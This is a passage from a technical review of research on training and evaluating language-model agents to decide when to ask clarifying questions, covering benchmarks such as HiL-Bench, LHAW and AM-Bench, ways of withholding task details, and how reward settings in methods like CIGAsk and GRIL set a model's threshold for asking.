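Whether a detail counts as findable also depends on the model. In *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), coding agents could ask a simulated user which files needed changing, although they could also work this out from the code. Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find, while Deepseek-v2 and Qwen 3 Coder asked immediately.

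Deepseek-v2 asked for file locations on 31% of issues. It solved 13.2% of the issues where it got the locations and 4.6% of the others. The two groups of issues may differ in difficulty, but a weak model may well need to ask for something that a stronger one can find. If the developer labels such a task as hard clear, the model may learn to guess because it can't complete the search. The developer should therefore base the label on what the model being trained can realistically find, and review it as the model improves.

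*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), tests whether agents ask for help when they need it. The researchers kept an incomplete task only if reference models that couldn't ask questions solved it at most 5% of the time. If models solve it more often, they can probably find or guess the missing detail. Hard clear tasks should pass the opposite check, that a capable model can complete them without asking.

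Some tests mix both kinds of task. According to *TRACE* (2026), CAR-bench gives an in-car assistant 58 tools and some ambiguous requests. The assistant should ask the driver only when it can't resolve the ambiguity itself.

### Incomplete tasks that read as complete

Models also can't rely on vague wording to find every gap, because some requests look complete until the model starts work. One database task in HiL-Bench requires a count of "quick pit stops", but nothing available to the agent defines how short a quick stop is. Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 11% of the gaps in such tasks when it had only the task text, and 61% when it could also explore the database.

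These training examples therefore have to let the model explore before it asks. An example response that asks immediately would teach the model to question requests that show no sign of a gap. Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter model in two separate runs, one on 120 database tasks and the other on 120 software tasks. After training, the model asked about more of the gaps and asked fewer irrelevant questions, and training in either domain also improved performance in the other. But every task had several gaps, so the result doesn't show whether the model would avoid asking questions when a task is complete.

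To cover both problems, a training set needs requests that look complete and requests that look incomplete, and each group needs some that are actually complete and some that are not.

| Request | Nothing is missing | A detail is missing |
|---|---|---|
| "Book the 9 a.m. flight to Vienna on 12 March" | One flight leaves at 9 a.m. | Two leave at 9 a.m., one cheaper and one refundable |
| "Book my flight to the Vienna conference" | The calendar lists the conference | The calendar has no entry |

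With equal numbers of all four, the wording doesn't help predict whether to ask.

ClariEdge has only part of this set. One of its ambiguous queries asks whether "the language that descended from Common Brittonic" is still spoken. The query sounds complete, but the retrieved documents describe three languages that fit, Welsh, Breton and Cornish. GPT-4o recognised 33% of the ambiguous queries with documents as ambiguous, and 60% of those without. The trained Granite-4.1-3B classified every query with documents correctly, including 46 ambiguous and 150 clear ones.

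That perfect score may overstate the model's ability, because none of the clear queries with documents were hard. The model could do well by asking whenever the documents describe several things of the type in the question. The ambiguous queries may also have been recognizable in other ways, since annotators wrote them separately and a program attached them to existing conversations, about a quarter of the time on a different topic. A fairer test would include clear queries with the same documents, such as "Is the Brittonic language of Brittany still spoken?", which can only mean Breton.

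## Deciding how much information to withhold

The tasks so far have been either underspecified or fully specified, but missing details differ in how much they matter. If a flight request lacks the date, a model that guesses will probably buy a useless ticket. If it lacks a seat preference, the traveller may end up in a middle seat. If it doesn't name an airline, the omission may not change the booking. A model trained to ask in all three cases would ask far too much, and one trained only on missing dates would get no practice with cases like the seat preference, where it is hardest to decide whether to ask. A developer who removes details from complete tasks therefore has to decide how much to remove and how the model should respond.

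### Three meanings of "degree"

The degree of underspecification can mean how many details were removed, how vague the remaining wording is, or how much the missing information affects the result. A developer directly controls the number of details and the wording. But whether a question is worth asking depends on the effect on the result, which is hard to predict from either.

*LHAW*, the benchmark of long tasks with details removed, allows a rough comparison by the number of missing details. On tasks that involve many tools, five models solved an average of 51% of requests missing one detail and 39% of those missing two, counting a request as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. When the models could ask a simulated user, the averages rose to 71% and 73%. The two groups contain different tasks (38 missing one detail and 62 missing two), so some of the difference may come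 from the tasks themselves.

Pranav M R and colleagues hid between 1 and 15 details from each training image's description, with every number equally likely, so that the model couldn't rely on asking a fixed number of questions. They also weighted details by importance, but weighted and unweighted scores had a correlation of at least 0.985. Each description had at least 20 details, so one detail rarely dominated, and the number hidden was a fair guide to the harm caused by hiding them. The number would be a worse guide in a task like booking a flight, where one missing date matters more than several missing preferences.

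Replacing a detail with a vague phrase can hurt an agent's performance more than deleting it, even though the phrase leaves more information in the request. One *LHAW* task asks for spreadsheet headers in sky blue and gives the colour code. One incomplete version deletes the colour, and another replaces it with "a specific shade of blue". Across 13 office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash solved 19% of requests with this kind of vague replacement, compared with 30% of those with deletions. *LHAW* suggests that a phrase like "the file" leads agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, while a deletion can leave a noticeable gap.

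Results from *AM-Bench* suggest the opposite. *AM-Bench* used 48 tasks, each with one complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, context or constraints (rules on what the agent may do) were either ambiguous or missing. It tested five models in four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's tool use, and ran every combination of model, harness and task version three times, for 20,160 runs. With complete requests, agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs, meaning they finished the task without breaking its rules.

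| Affected information | Success when ambiguous | Success when missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Context | 27.8% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 33.7% | 0.0% |

Results on the two benchmarks probably differ because they use different kinds of vague wording. An ambiguous *AM-Bench* request has several possible readings, and the agent sometimes picks the right one. In an *LHAW* request, "the file" gives the agent little information and obscures the fact that a name is missing.

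A larger gap can also be easier to recover from, because the agent is more likely to notice it. *AM-Bench* estimates how often agents would succeed if those that asked a question then performed as well as they did with the complete request. The success rate would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% with a missing goal, but only from 25.0% to 31.6% with an ambiguous one.

Agents finished 77.5% of the tasks with missing constraints, slightly more than with complete requests, but they scored zero because every finished run broke a rule that nobody had told the agent about. Training on such tasks is risky. If the complete and incomplete versions differ only in whether they state a rule, the model may learn to ask for permission whenever a request states no rules, which is true of most requests. The incomplete version needs some hint that a rule might exist, such as a folder of passwords.

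### Unclear wording with the same result

Grading requests by clarity comes from research on search assistants. *Building and Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogue Corpora with Clarifying Questions* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2021) describes ClariQ, a data set based on about 300 search topics. Annotators scored each request from 1 (little or no need for clarification) to 4 (highly ambiguous).

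| Score | Request |
|---|---|
| 1 | "What is average charitable donation?" |
| 2 | "How to prepare for the GMAT?" |
| 3 | "What is von Willebrand Disease?" |
| 4 | "I'm looking for information on worm" |

On the data set's Hugging Face page, a score of 4 means that a search engine couldn't guess the user's intent. Two annotators scored each request, and a third decided when they disagreed. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78. The researchers designed the data set for the *ConvAI3* (2020) competition, where one of the tasks was to predict the score.

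These scores measure how unclear a request seems to a reader, not how much a wrong guess would matter. For example, the request about von Willebrand disease, a bleeding disorder, scores 3, although many people who ask about it would be happy with a general explanation.

In *CLARA*, Shukla, Tib and Garg (2026) measured the effect on the answer instead. They studied questions such as "How common are TP53 mutations in lung adenocarcinoma?" The question doesn't specify whether to count all mutations that alter the protein or only those that cut it short, whether to include patients whose tumours weren't tested for mutations, or whether to include samples from tumours that have returned or spread.

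Their program calculates the answer under two readings and asks the user only if the answers differ by more than 5 percentage points or by more than 10% of their average. It would not ask if the answers were 40% and 43%, but it would if they were 2.0% and 2.3%. In 215 of 330 comparisons (65%), the difference stayed within these limits, so asking would have been unnecessary even though the wording was unclear.

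That proportion depends heavily on the mix of ambiguities. The definition of a mutation changed the answer materially in 79 of 82 comparisons, the choice of patients in 17 of 124, and the choice of samples in 19 of 124. With equal numbers of each type, about 58% of the ambiguities would have been harmless.

The method also needs to identify the possible readings correctly. In a separate test of 120 questions, 60 of which needed clarification, the program asked for clarification on all 60 and on 13 of the others. All 13 concerned the choice of patients. Most of these false alarms probably occurred because the program asks as a precaution when it can't tell which readings to compare. A version that used only a trained text classifier to identify the readings asked for clarification needlessly on 2 questions but failed to ask on one that needed it.

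The effect is harder to measure when the result is a long report. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that search for sources and write such reports. It collects 176 cases in which a researcher added information to a question after an unsatisfactory answer. The original question lacked scope (such as a time or place) in 45% of cases, precise terminology in 37%, and preferences about the answer in 33%.

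UNDERSPEC-DR removes each type of information from benchmark questions, singly and together, and scores the resulting reports against the original question. The table gives average scores out of 100 for three agents.

| Benchmark | Complete | No preferences | No scope | No precise terms | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | 75 | 65 | 59 | 55 | 28 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | 48 | 47 | 43 | 44 | 30 |
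| DeepResearch Bench | 43 | 42 | 39 | 34 | 24 |

Missing preferences usually did little harm. The 10-point drop on ResearchQA comes from only 27 questions, and the columns don't all cover the same questions. For ResearchQA, Wen and colleagues made 499 questions with everything removed (the last column) but only 539 with a single type removed, so a typical question had only about one type to remove. Combining the single edits would therefore have changed little. The much lower scores in the last column suggest that the rewriting model, which was told to remove "all the important details", cut more from each question than the single edits did.

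Removing the same type of detail, such as scope, can lower the score on one task and not on another. When a question about a drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery no longer mentioned the surgery, one agent wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Removing "moderate-to-severe" from a question about a skin condition left the score at 1.0. A developer therefore can't label every missing scope "ask" and every missing preference "proceed", and needs a way to measure the effect of each missing detail.

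### Sorting gaps by what agents do without the detail

The *LHAW* researchers sort gaps by running agents on the incomplete tasks. A language model first splits each complete request into pieces of information about the goal, the constraints, the inputs or the context. It scores every piece for criticality (how badly the task would fail with a wrong value) and guessability (how easily an agent could recover the right one), using 0, 0.5 or 1. The priority for removal is

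criticality × (1 − guessability).

A required output filename that appears nowhere else has a priority of 1. An essential input file that the agent could find by listing a folder has a priority of 0.5.

The scores only help to choose candidates. Agents then attempt each incomplete task several times, and the outcomes determine its class:

- In an *outcome-critical* task, every attempt fails.
- In a *divergent* task, some attempts succeed, but they don't all end in the same state.
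- In a *benign* task, every attempt reaches the same successful result.
- A *new task* is one where the attempts agree on a result that satisfies the shortened request but not the original. For example, shortening a request for users aged 18 to 34 to "Find me all users" produces a complete request for something else.

Deleting information from the 13 office tasks produced 233 candidates, of which 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. Labelling all of them "ask" would be wrong for the benign and new tasks, which make up 14% of the total. The researchers discarded new tasks and selected 285 incomplete tasks from three benchmarks. The table gives approximate average success rates for five models on the 100 tasks that involve many tools, again counting the best of three attempts.

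| Class | Complete request | Detail missing, no user | Detail missing, user available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | 95% | 10% | 63% |
| Divergent | 97% | 65% | 73% |
| Benign | 97% | 94% | 94% |

Without a user, the difference between the classes is partly built in, because the researchers defined the classes by the results of similar runs. The last column, which is more informative, shows that access to a user recovered about 60% of the loss on outcome-critical tasks but only about a quarter on divergent ones. Models may often fail to detect a missing detail when they can produce a plausible result without it, so training could help most on divergent tasks.

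The classes also depend on the model. Without a user, GPT-5.2 solved none of the 31 outcome-critical coding tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45%. The label should therefore depend on the model being trained, as with hard clear tasks.

Running only a few attempts per task gives noisy results. If an agent guesses a detail correctly 30% of the time, all three of three attempts will fail about a third of the time, and the task will look outcome-critical. With ten attempts, that happens about 3% of the time.

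### One task at four levels

An agent can also proceed and state its assumption, rather than asking or guessing silently. For example, it might say "I have used sales before tax." Stating the assumption takes less of the user's time than a question and lets them correct a mistake.

Suppose a question costs 1 and an unnoticed wrong result costs 5, as in the booking example. Reading a stated assumption costs 0.1, and if it is wrong, correcting it and waiting for a new result costs 2. If e is the probability that the agent's guess is wrong, the expected costs are

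- 5e for guessing silently,
- 0.1 + 2e for stating an assumption,
- 1 for asking.

The complete request is "Draw a bar chart of our monthly sales in Austria in 2025, before tax." Each of the other versions lacks one detail.

| Change to the request | Chance of a wrong guess | Guess silently | State assumption | Ask | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | Draw the chart |
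| No "bar" | 1% | 0.05 | 0.12 | 1 | Draw the chart |
| No "before tax" | 20% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1 | Draw it and state the assumption |
| "Our new market" instead of "Austria" | 67% | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1 | Ask which market |

The chance of a wrong guess is 67% in the last row because the company entered three new markets that year. Deleting "in Austria" altogether would have changed the task to charting all sales. A gap can also fall in the middle if a mistake would be less serious, because halving the harm from errors reduces the expected loss as much as halving their probability.

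With these penalties, the agent should guess silently when the chance of a mistake is below about 3%, state its assumption between 3% and 45%, and ask above 45%. If it can't state an assumption, it should ask from 20%. Training data that allows only silent guesses and questions therefore teaches the model to ask about some gaps where it would be better to state an assumption.

The note has no advantage when the user can't undo the result. If correcting a wrong assumption is as bad as leaving it unnoticed, as with a non-refundable ticket, the agent's threshold for asking should return to 20%. The note also helps only if the user reads it. If half of the wrong assumptions go unnoticed, the threshold should be 26% instead of 45%.

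Wen and colleagues found that when every type of detail was missing on DeepResearch Bench, the agent DR Tulu stated an assumption in 51% of runs and asked a question in 1%. Across the three agents, reports with stated assumptions lost more quality than those that showed no awareness of a gap in three of the four conditions. Stating assumptions may not have caused the larger loss, because, as Wen and colleagues note, agents may overlook mild gaps and recognise severe ones. The main reason to state an assumption is to let the user correct it if it is wrong, which couldn't happen here because the scoring ended with the first report.

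Stating assumptions may be especially useful in long reports because little else reveals that a report answers the wrong question. Removing details from the request didn't significantly change how often the cited sources supported the claims, so reports that answered the wrong question were about as well sourced as those that answered the right one.

Models can already adjust to some extent to how much a question would inconvenience the user. *LHAW* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with two prompts, one saying that a supervisor was waiting to answer its questions and the other that the user was a busy executive. The model asked the supervisor 266 questions in 300 runs and the executive 124. Being able to ask questions raised its average progress on the tasks by 25.6 points with the supervisor and 16.7 with the executive. It kept about two-thirds of the benefit with less than half the questions, which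 suggests that it mostly dropped the less useful ones.

### Training on the middle levels

Researchers built most of these graded sets to test models, not to train them. A limited search found no study comparing the same model trained with different amounts of missing information, so the choice between the approaches below is based mainly on argument rather than experimental evidence.

The closest study is *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026), which made two incomplete versions of each of 4,930 real queries. The intent-vague version blurs what the user wants done but keeps the details, and the fully vague version also removes most of the details. For example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points on its economic implications becomes "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications" in the intent-vague version and "Help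 me work on this article" in the fully vague one. The study used these queries to train Qwen3.5-27B by reinforcement learning on conversations prepared in advance. The table shows how often the model asked a question.

| Qwen3.5-27B | Complete | Intent-vague | Fully vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.6% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Prompted to ask | 42.8% | 38.4% | 47.2% |
| Trained | 5.2% | 88.4% | 91.2% |

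Prompting raised the rate of asking on all three versions, while training taught the model to tell complete queries from incomplete ones. But the trained model treated the two incomplete versions almost alike, and the benchmark counts asking as correct for both. Many people would guess that a user who makes the first vague request about the article wants a summary. The untrained model's scores for covering what the user wanted also suggest a middle level, at 0.58 for complete queries, 0.49 for intent-vague ones and 0.38 for fully vague ones. For some intent-vague queries, stating an assumption might have been better than asking.

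Dropping the middle levels, as Qiu and colleagues in effect did with their mathematics problems, avoids such doubtful labels, but the data then doesn't show the model where its threshold should be. If the chart data included only the missing "bar" and the missing country, a model could start asking at any probability between 1% and 67% and still fit the data perfectly. The model would also get no practice at stating assumptions. In the *LHAW* office tasks, dropping divergent tasks would discard a quarter of the usable candidates.

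Merging levels keeps the examples but makes the labels cruder. In *Unsupervised Question Clarity Prediction Through Retrieved Item Coherency*, Arabzadeh, Seifikar and Clarke (2022) treated requests with ClariQ scores of 1 or 2 as clear and those with scores of 3 or 4 as needing a question. That is reasonable for testing a yes-or-no classifier, but in training it would give opposite labels to the requests about the GMAT and von Willebrand disease, which differ little in how much a question would help.

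Labelling by measured loss follows the decision rule more closely. The developer runs the model several times on the complete and incomplete versions of a task, without a user, and multiplies the difference in success rates by the penalty for a wrong result. For example, if that penalty is 5, success rates of 90% and 70% give an expected loss from guessing of 0.2 × 5 = 1, the same as the penalty for asking a question. If the result is easy to undo, the label should be to proceed and state an assumption. When a gap has only a few plausible readings, the developer can instead carry out the task under each reading and compare the results, as Shukla and colleagues did.

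Measuring the loss takes many runs. With ten runs of each version, the 20-point difference above has a margin of error of about 34 points, so many labels near the thresholds would be wrong. It is safer to discard those borderline tasks or accept either response to them, and to keep the middle-level tasks whose label is clear. Reinforcement learning can use the outcomes of the model's own attempts instead of fixed labels, which also keeps the measured loss up to date as the model improves.

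A third approach introduces the levels from easy to hard. Training starts with complete tasks and severe gaps, where asking is clearly better than guessing, and adds the middle levels later because they are harder to learn. When a guess is wrong only 30% of the time, the average penalty is 1.5 for guessing and 1 for asking, but each guess receives a penalty of either 0 or 5, so a few attempts may teach the model the wrong choice. However, the model may first learn to ask about every gap and then have to unlearn it. The order of training strongly affected refusals in the banking experiment, so a developer shouldn't assume that the effects of the first stage will fade. Including harmless gaps from the start should reduce the risk that the model learns to ask too often.

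Labelling tasks by measured loss and discarding borderline ones looks like the best default. Benign tasks should stay in the data with the label "proceed", because they are hard examples of clear tasks. They count as fully specified when the developer calculates the underspecified share. The test set should include the middle levels of withheld information even if the training set omits them, because a model's responses to complete tasks and severe gaps show little about where its threshold for asking lies.

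## Setting rewards and penalties to fit the mixture

In reinforcement learning, the threshold for asking depends on both the reward and the share of underspecified tasks, so a developer has to choose the two together. The same reward can lead a model to ask about nearly everything if it is trained on one data set and almost never if it is trained on another.

### The threshold implied by a reward

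Suppose a model gains *a* points for asking about an underspecified task and loses *m* points for failing to ask. On a fully specified task, it loses *f* points for asking and gains *s* points for proceeding. If p is the probability that the task is underspecified, asking scores p × a − (1 − p) × f on average, and proceeding scores (1 − p) × s − p × m. Asking is better when p exceeds

(f + s) / (a + m + f + s).

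CIGAsk, the method that Li and colleagues used on questions about financial tables, includes a bonus of this kind. The model gains ρ for asking about an ambiguous question, loses ρ for either error, and gets 0 for correctly not asking. The threshold is ρ/(3ρ), or one-third. If correctly not asking also earned ρ, the threshold would be one-half. The size of ρ doesn't affect the threshold in either case.

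A model that can't tell ambiguous questions from clear ones can only estimate p as the share of ambiguous questions in its training data. With this bonus alone, it would never ask for clarification on the financial tables, where that share is 16%, and would always ask on AmbigNQ's search questions, where it is 79%.

The share of underspecified tasks in training also matters for a model that can partly tell the two kinds of task apart. If 10% of requests in real use are underspecified, then by the odds formula a threshold of one-third in training becomes 23% in real use when 16% of the training tasks were underspecified, and 1.5% when 79% were.

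A developer can offset the share of underspecified tasks in the training mixture by changing the penalty for needless questions. The table assumes a base rate of 10%, a target threshold of 20% in real use, and rewards of +1 for asking about an underspecified task, −1 for failing to ask, and 0 for correctly proceeding.

| Underspecified share in training | Threshold needed in training | Penalty for a needless question |
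|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.5 |
| 31% | 50% | 2 |
| 50% | 69% | 4.5 |
| 79% | 89% | 17 |

The last penalty is probably too large to be practical. A few needless questions early in training could stop the model from asking before it has learned when asking helps.

These thresholds also assume that training preserves the ratios between the rewards. CIGAsk uses GRPO, which can cancel those ratios because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. That would move the threshold for CIGAsk's bonus from one-third towards one-half.

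### CIGAsk's bonus in practice

CIGAsk adds two rewards to a score for the final answer. The bonus above teaches the model when to ask, and the other reward, counterfactual information gain, teaches it what to ask. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the right answer without and then with the user's reply, and the reward is 0.3 times the change in the natural logarithm of that probability. For example, if a reply of "fiscal year 2019" raises the probability from 10% to 50%, the question earns 0.3 × ln 5, or about 0.48. Li and colleagues limit this reward to between −0.15 and 0.6.

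The information-gain reward has little direct effect on how often the model asks, because the method compares each question's reward only with those of other questions about the same task. Questions with above-average rewards become more likely, and those with below-average rewards become less likely. If the model asks only one question across all its attempts at a task, that question's reward equals the average, so it gets no credit from this reward.

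The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,952 test questions. The answer score, from 0 to 1, measures word overlap with the right answer.

| Training | Answer score | Ask recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Plus reinforcement learning on the answer score | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Answer score and information gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
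| Answer score and bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three rewards | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

Adding the bonus to the other two rewards raised recall by 70 points and false alarms by 22. If the model without the bonus had its threshold lowered until its false alarms also reached 26%, its recall would be about 58%, under the bell-curve assumption used earlier. So about 41 of the 70 points would come from a lower threshold and 29 from better discrimination. Adding the information-gain reward to the bonus mostly lowered the threshold, as estimated by the same method, but it also improved the answers.

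In the rows without the bonus, the model hardly asked at all, even though a well-formed question carried no penalty and an ideal learner would have asked whenever the reply might help. The model had started from a version that never asked in tests, and its questions often failed. Sometimes it wrote both the question and the user's answer, and sometimes it just restated the query. Removing the bonus roughly doubled the rate of such failures. An implied threshold therefore describes the best policy for a reward, which a model may not reach within 300 training steps.

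The researchers also varied ρ.

| ρ | Answer score | Ask recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.702 | 68.1% | 17.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.703 | 78.9% | 18.8% |

Changing ρ moves the threshold only because ρ doesn't scale the other rewards. If a reply improves the answer score by 0.4 on ambiguous questions and by nothing on clear ones, the threshold is ρ/(3ρ + 0.4), which is 14%, 23% and 26% for ρ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. A larger ρ should therefore make the model slightly more reluctant to ask. Both rates do fall between 0.3 and 0.5, but contrary to this prediction, they rise between 0.1 and 0.3. Each result comes from one run, so the differences may be partly noise. Changing the penalty for needless questions relative to the other terms is a more sensible way to move the threshold than scaling the whole bonus.

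The quality of the simulated user also mattered. Recall was 85.6% when a 7-billion-parameter model replaced GPT-4o as the simulator, but 46.2% with a 3-billion-parameter model. In a check of eight replies from each, all of the larger simulator's replies were consistent with what the user wanted, but only one of the smaller simulator's was. When replies are often wrong, asking helps less, and the model being trained learns to ask less.

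### The same reward with different models

Li and colleagues also trained three other models with the same data and rewards. The last column shows the estimated probability of ambiguity at which each model starts asking. The estimates assume bell curves of equal width and a 16% share.

| Model | Ask recall | False-alarm rate | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9% | 17.9% | 22% |
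| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.3% | 26.0% | 11% |
| Zephyr-7B | 71.2% | 4.4% | 41% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 81.3% | 3.1% | 42% |

Gemma-2-9B had slightly lower recall than the larger Qwen model but about an eighth as many false alarms, so it was better at telling underspecified tasks from fully specified ones and also had a higher threshold for asking. If 16% of tasks were underspecified, about 61% of the Qwen model's questions would be needless, compared with 17% of Gemma's.

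The estimated thresholds are rough because each rests on a single point and an assumed curve. Even so, they suggest that the data and reward alone don't determine the threshold. The models began with different habits and abilities, and training may have stopped before they reached the best policy. A developer who switches to a new base model should therefore measure the threshold again, even if everything else stays the same.

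### When every attempt makes the same choice

GRPO trains a model on differences in reward between attempts at the same task. Suppose a model makes five attempts at an ambiguous question and never asks for clarification. Every attempt loses ρ, so subtracting the group's average reward cancels the penalty. If two of the five guess the right year, their advantages are positive, but this only teaches the model to guess better. When none of the attempts ask, or all of them do, the group contains no evidence about whether asking scores higher than not asking.

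If the model asks on a fraction x of its attempts, the chance that five attempts include both asking and not asking is 1 − x⁵ − (1 − x)⁵. This is about 10% when x is 2%, 67% at 20%, 94% at 50%, and 10% again at 98%. Training therefore changes the rate of asking slowly at first if the model almost never asks, and a model that has learned to ask about everything is just as hard to correct.

More attempts per task make a group more likely to include both asking and proceeding. At a 2% rate of asking, 16 attempts include both choices 28% of the time. A developer can also start from a model that already asks on a fair share of attempts, or force some attempts to ask and others to proceed. Tracking how many groups contain both choices, separately for underspecified and fully specified tasks, is useful because the penalty for needless questions has no effect, however large it is, if the fully specified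 groups never include a question.

### A heavy penalty for needless questions

GRIL, the method that Qiu and colleagues used on mathematics problems with a missing sentence, rewards the two parts of an episode separately. On an incomplete problem, the model scores

0.3 × D × 0.5ⁿ + 0.7 × C,

where D is a reward for reporting the gap, n is the number of turns before it does so, and C is a reward for a correct final answer. On a complete problem, it scores C for a correct answer and loses 2 for reporting a gap that isn't there.

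Qiu and colleagues don't state the sizes of D and C. If both are 1 and the model solves two-thirds of the problems after getting the missing sentence, reporting the gap immediately scores about 0.77. If guessing first would score nothing, the threshold is 2/(2 + 0.77), or 72%.

But a wrong guess doesn't end the episode. After the training program returns feedback that the answer is incorrect, the model can still report the gap and solve the problem. If it does so on its second turn, guessing first loses only 0.15 points and the threshold rises to 93%. This high threshold helps explain why the trained models gave so few false alarms, although they gave few before training too.

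The even mixture and the heavy penalty offset each other. With a 10% base rate, a threshold of 72% after training on a 50% share becomes 22% in real use, close to the target for the booking example. With the same mixture but only CIGAsk's bonus, the threshold in real use would be about 5%.

The other reward settings mattered less. Changing the weights from 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.2 and 0.8, or to 0.4 and 0.6, left detection between 91% and 93%. The formula predicts little change because each pair implies a threshold between 71% and 73%. When Qiu and colleagues removed the discount for late reports, detection fell from 93.6% to 89.4%, the share of problems solved rose from 61.7% to 65.9%, and responses became almost twice as long. They report no results for other sizes of the needless-question penalty, which should affect the threshold most.

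They compared GRIL with supervised fine-tuning on two sets of incomplete problems, 865 from GSM8K and 1,130 from MetaMATH.

| Model | Test set | Solved, fine-tuning | Solved, GRIL | Gaps detected, fine-tuning | Gaps detected, GRIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 31.6% | 61.6% | 64.6% | 90.8% |
| | MetaMATH | 31.1% | 58.4% | 60.4% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | 62.7% | 73.5% | 90.3% | 88.0% |
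| | MetaMATH | 56.1% | 72.5% | 83.9% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | 48.4% | 52.3% | 82.4% | 84.6% |
| | MetaMATH | 41.3% | 45.2% | 81.8% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GSM8K | 63.6% | 72.8% | 92.8% | 96.5% |
| | MetaMATH | 63.0% | 65.8% | 90.3% | 95.2% |

Models trained with GRIL solved more problems than fine-tuned models in all eight comparisons, but the fine-tuned models detected more gaps in two of them. Some of GRIL's advantage comes from better mathematics rather than better decisions about when to ask. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on complete GSM8K problems rose from 52.0% to 69.7% during training.

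The comparison may also be uneven. GPT-4o-mini wrote the fine-tuning conversations, which typically began with an incomplete problem, while half of GRIL's problems were complete. The fine-tuned models may therefore have learned a lower threshold for reporting a gap. Without their false-alarm rates, it isn't clear whether they detected gaps well or reported them too readily.

### Preferences from simulated future turns

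CIGAsk and GRIL both require labels that mark which training tasks are underspecified. These labels can be expensive, and they reflect the annotators' standard for ambiguity. Other methods instead reward a question based on whether it leads to a better result.

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) started with search questions that different annotators had answered differently. They treated each answer as the one a particular simulated user wanted. For every search question, a model wrote six clarifying questions and one direct answer. The simulated users replied to each clarifying question, the model then answered the search question, and the researchers counted how many users got the answer they wanted.

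Suppose three users expect three different answers. A direct answer satisfies at most one of them. If a clarifying question leads to the right answer for two, the question is preferred. If a direct answer satisfies as many users as the question does, the direct answer is preferred. The researchers then trained the model on these preferences with direct preference optimisation.

Favouring direct answers in a tie is equivalent to a tiny penalty for asking, so the model should still ask if that satisfies even one more user in a hundred. A developer who wants fewer clarifying questions could subtract a fixed amount from each one's score before ranking the responses.

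After this training, a Llama 2 model asked for clarification on 56% of test questions, and its answers scored 24.3 out of 100. When the same proportion of questions was chosen at random, the score was 23.4. The model's choices of when to ask agreed with the human labels for ambiguity 53.7% of the time, versus 52.1% for random choices. A separate classifier agreed with the labels 59.0% of the time, but using it to decide when to ask lowered the score to 23.9. The labels therefore only partly predict when asking helps this model.

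Asking also helped on unambiguous questions, where a version of the system that always asked scored 38.3 and one that always answered directly scored 25.4. The simulated users knew the expected answer, so their replies probably contained hints, even though the researchers discarded any reply that included the answer itself. Real users who ask a factual question usually don't know the answer, so a simulated user who does can teach a model to ask about complete requests. It is safer for the simulated user to know only what the real user would know, such as which year they meant.

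### Changing the cost of a question

In their 2016 film-question experiments, Li and colleagues gave the student 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, and subtracted an adjustable penalty of 0 to 2 for asking. If a reply raises the chance of a correct answer from c₀ to c₁, asking raises the expected reward when 2 × (c₁ − c₀) exceeds the penalty, which is impossible at a penalty of 2. A student who improves from 30% to 90% should ask at any penalty below 1.2, and one who improves from 85% to 95% only at a penalty below 0.2.

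The results followed this pattern. As the penalty for asking rose, students with flawed tasks asked less often and answered less accurately. Students with intact tasks stopped asking at lower penalties. On a task where the teacher's reply contained the answer, students with intact tasks also asked when the penalty was low.

Those students did not receive the penalty for asking as an input, so they had to be trained separately for each penalty. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) put the penalty in the prompt instead. Their model can answer directly, ask one question, or list answers to several interpretations. Its reward is an accuracy score from 0 to 100, minus a penalty for asking and a penalty for each word of the answer. During training, the penalty for a question was 0, 2 or 20.

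For each query and pair of penalties, the researchers found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward across all interpretations. They used the average because the single highest-scoring conversation may be a direct answer that was right by luck. They then fine-tuned the model on the best conversations that followed that sequence, and repeated the process three times.

The table shows how often models asked on AmbigQA.

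| Model | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 54.8% | 42.7% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 23.6% | 34.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 33.9% | 29.8% | 22.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often as the penalty for asking rose. Gemini 3 Flash asked less often, but its rate changed less than the trained model's. At penalties not used in training, the trained model's rate of asking was between its rates at the neighbouring penalties.

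The model was less reliable at choosing which individual queries to ask about. For some queries, raising the penalty for asking from 0 to 20 changed whether a question was worth asking. The model made the right change in 45% of those cases on AmbigQA and 62% on the financial tables. The overall rate of asking can therefore look right even when the model often asks about the wrong queries.
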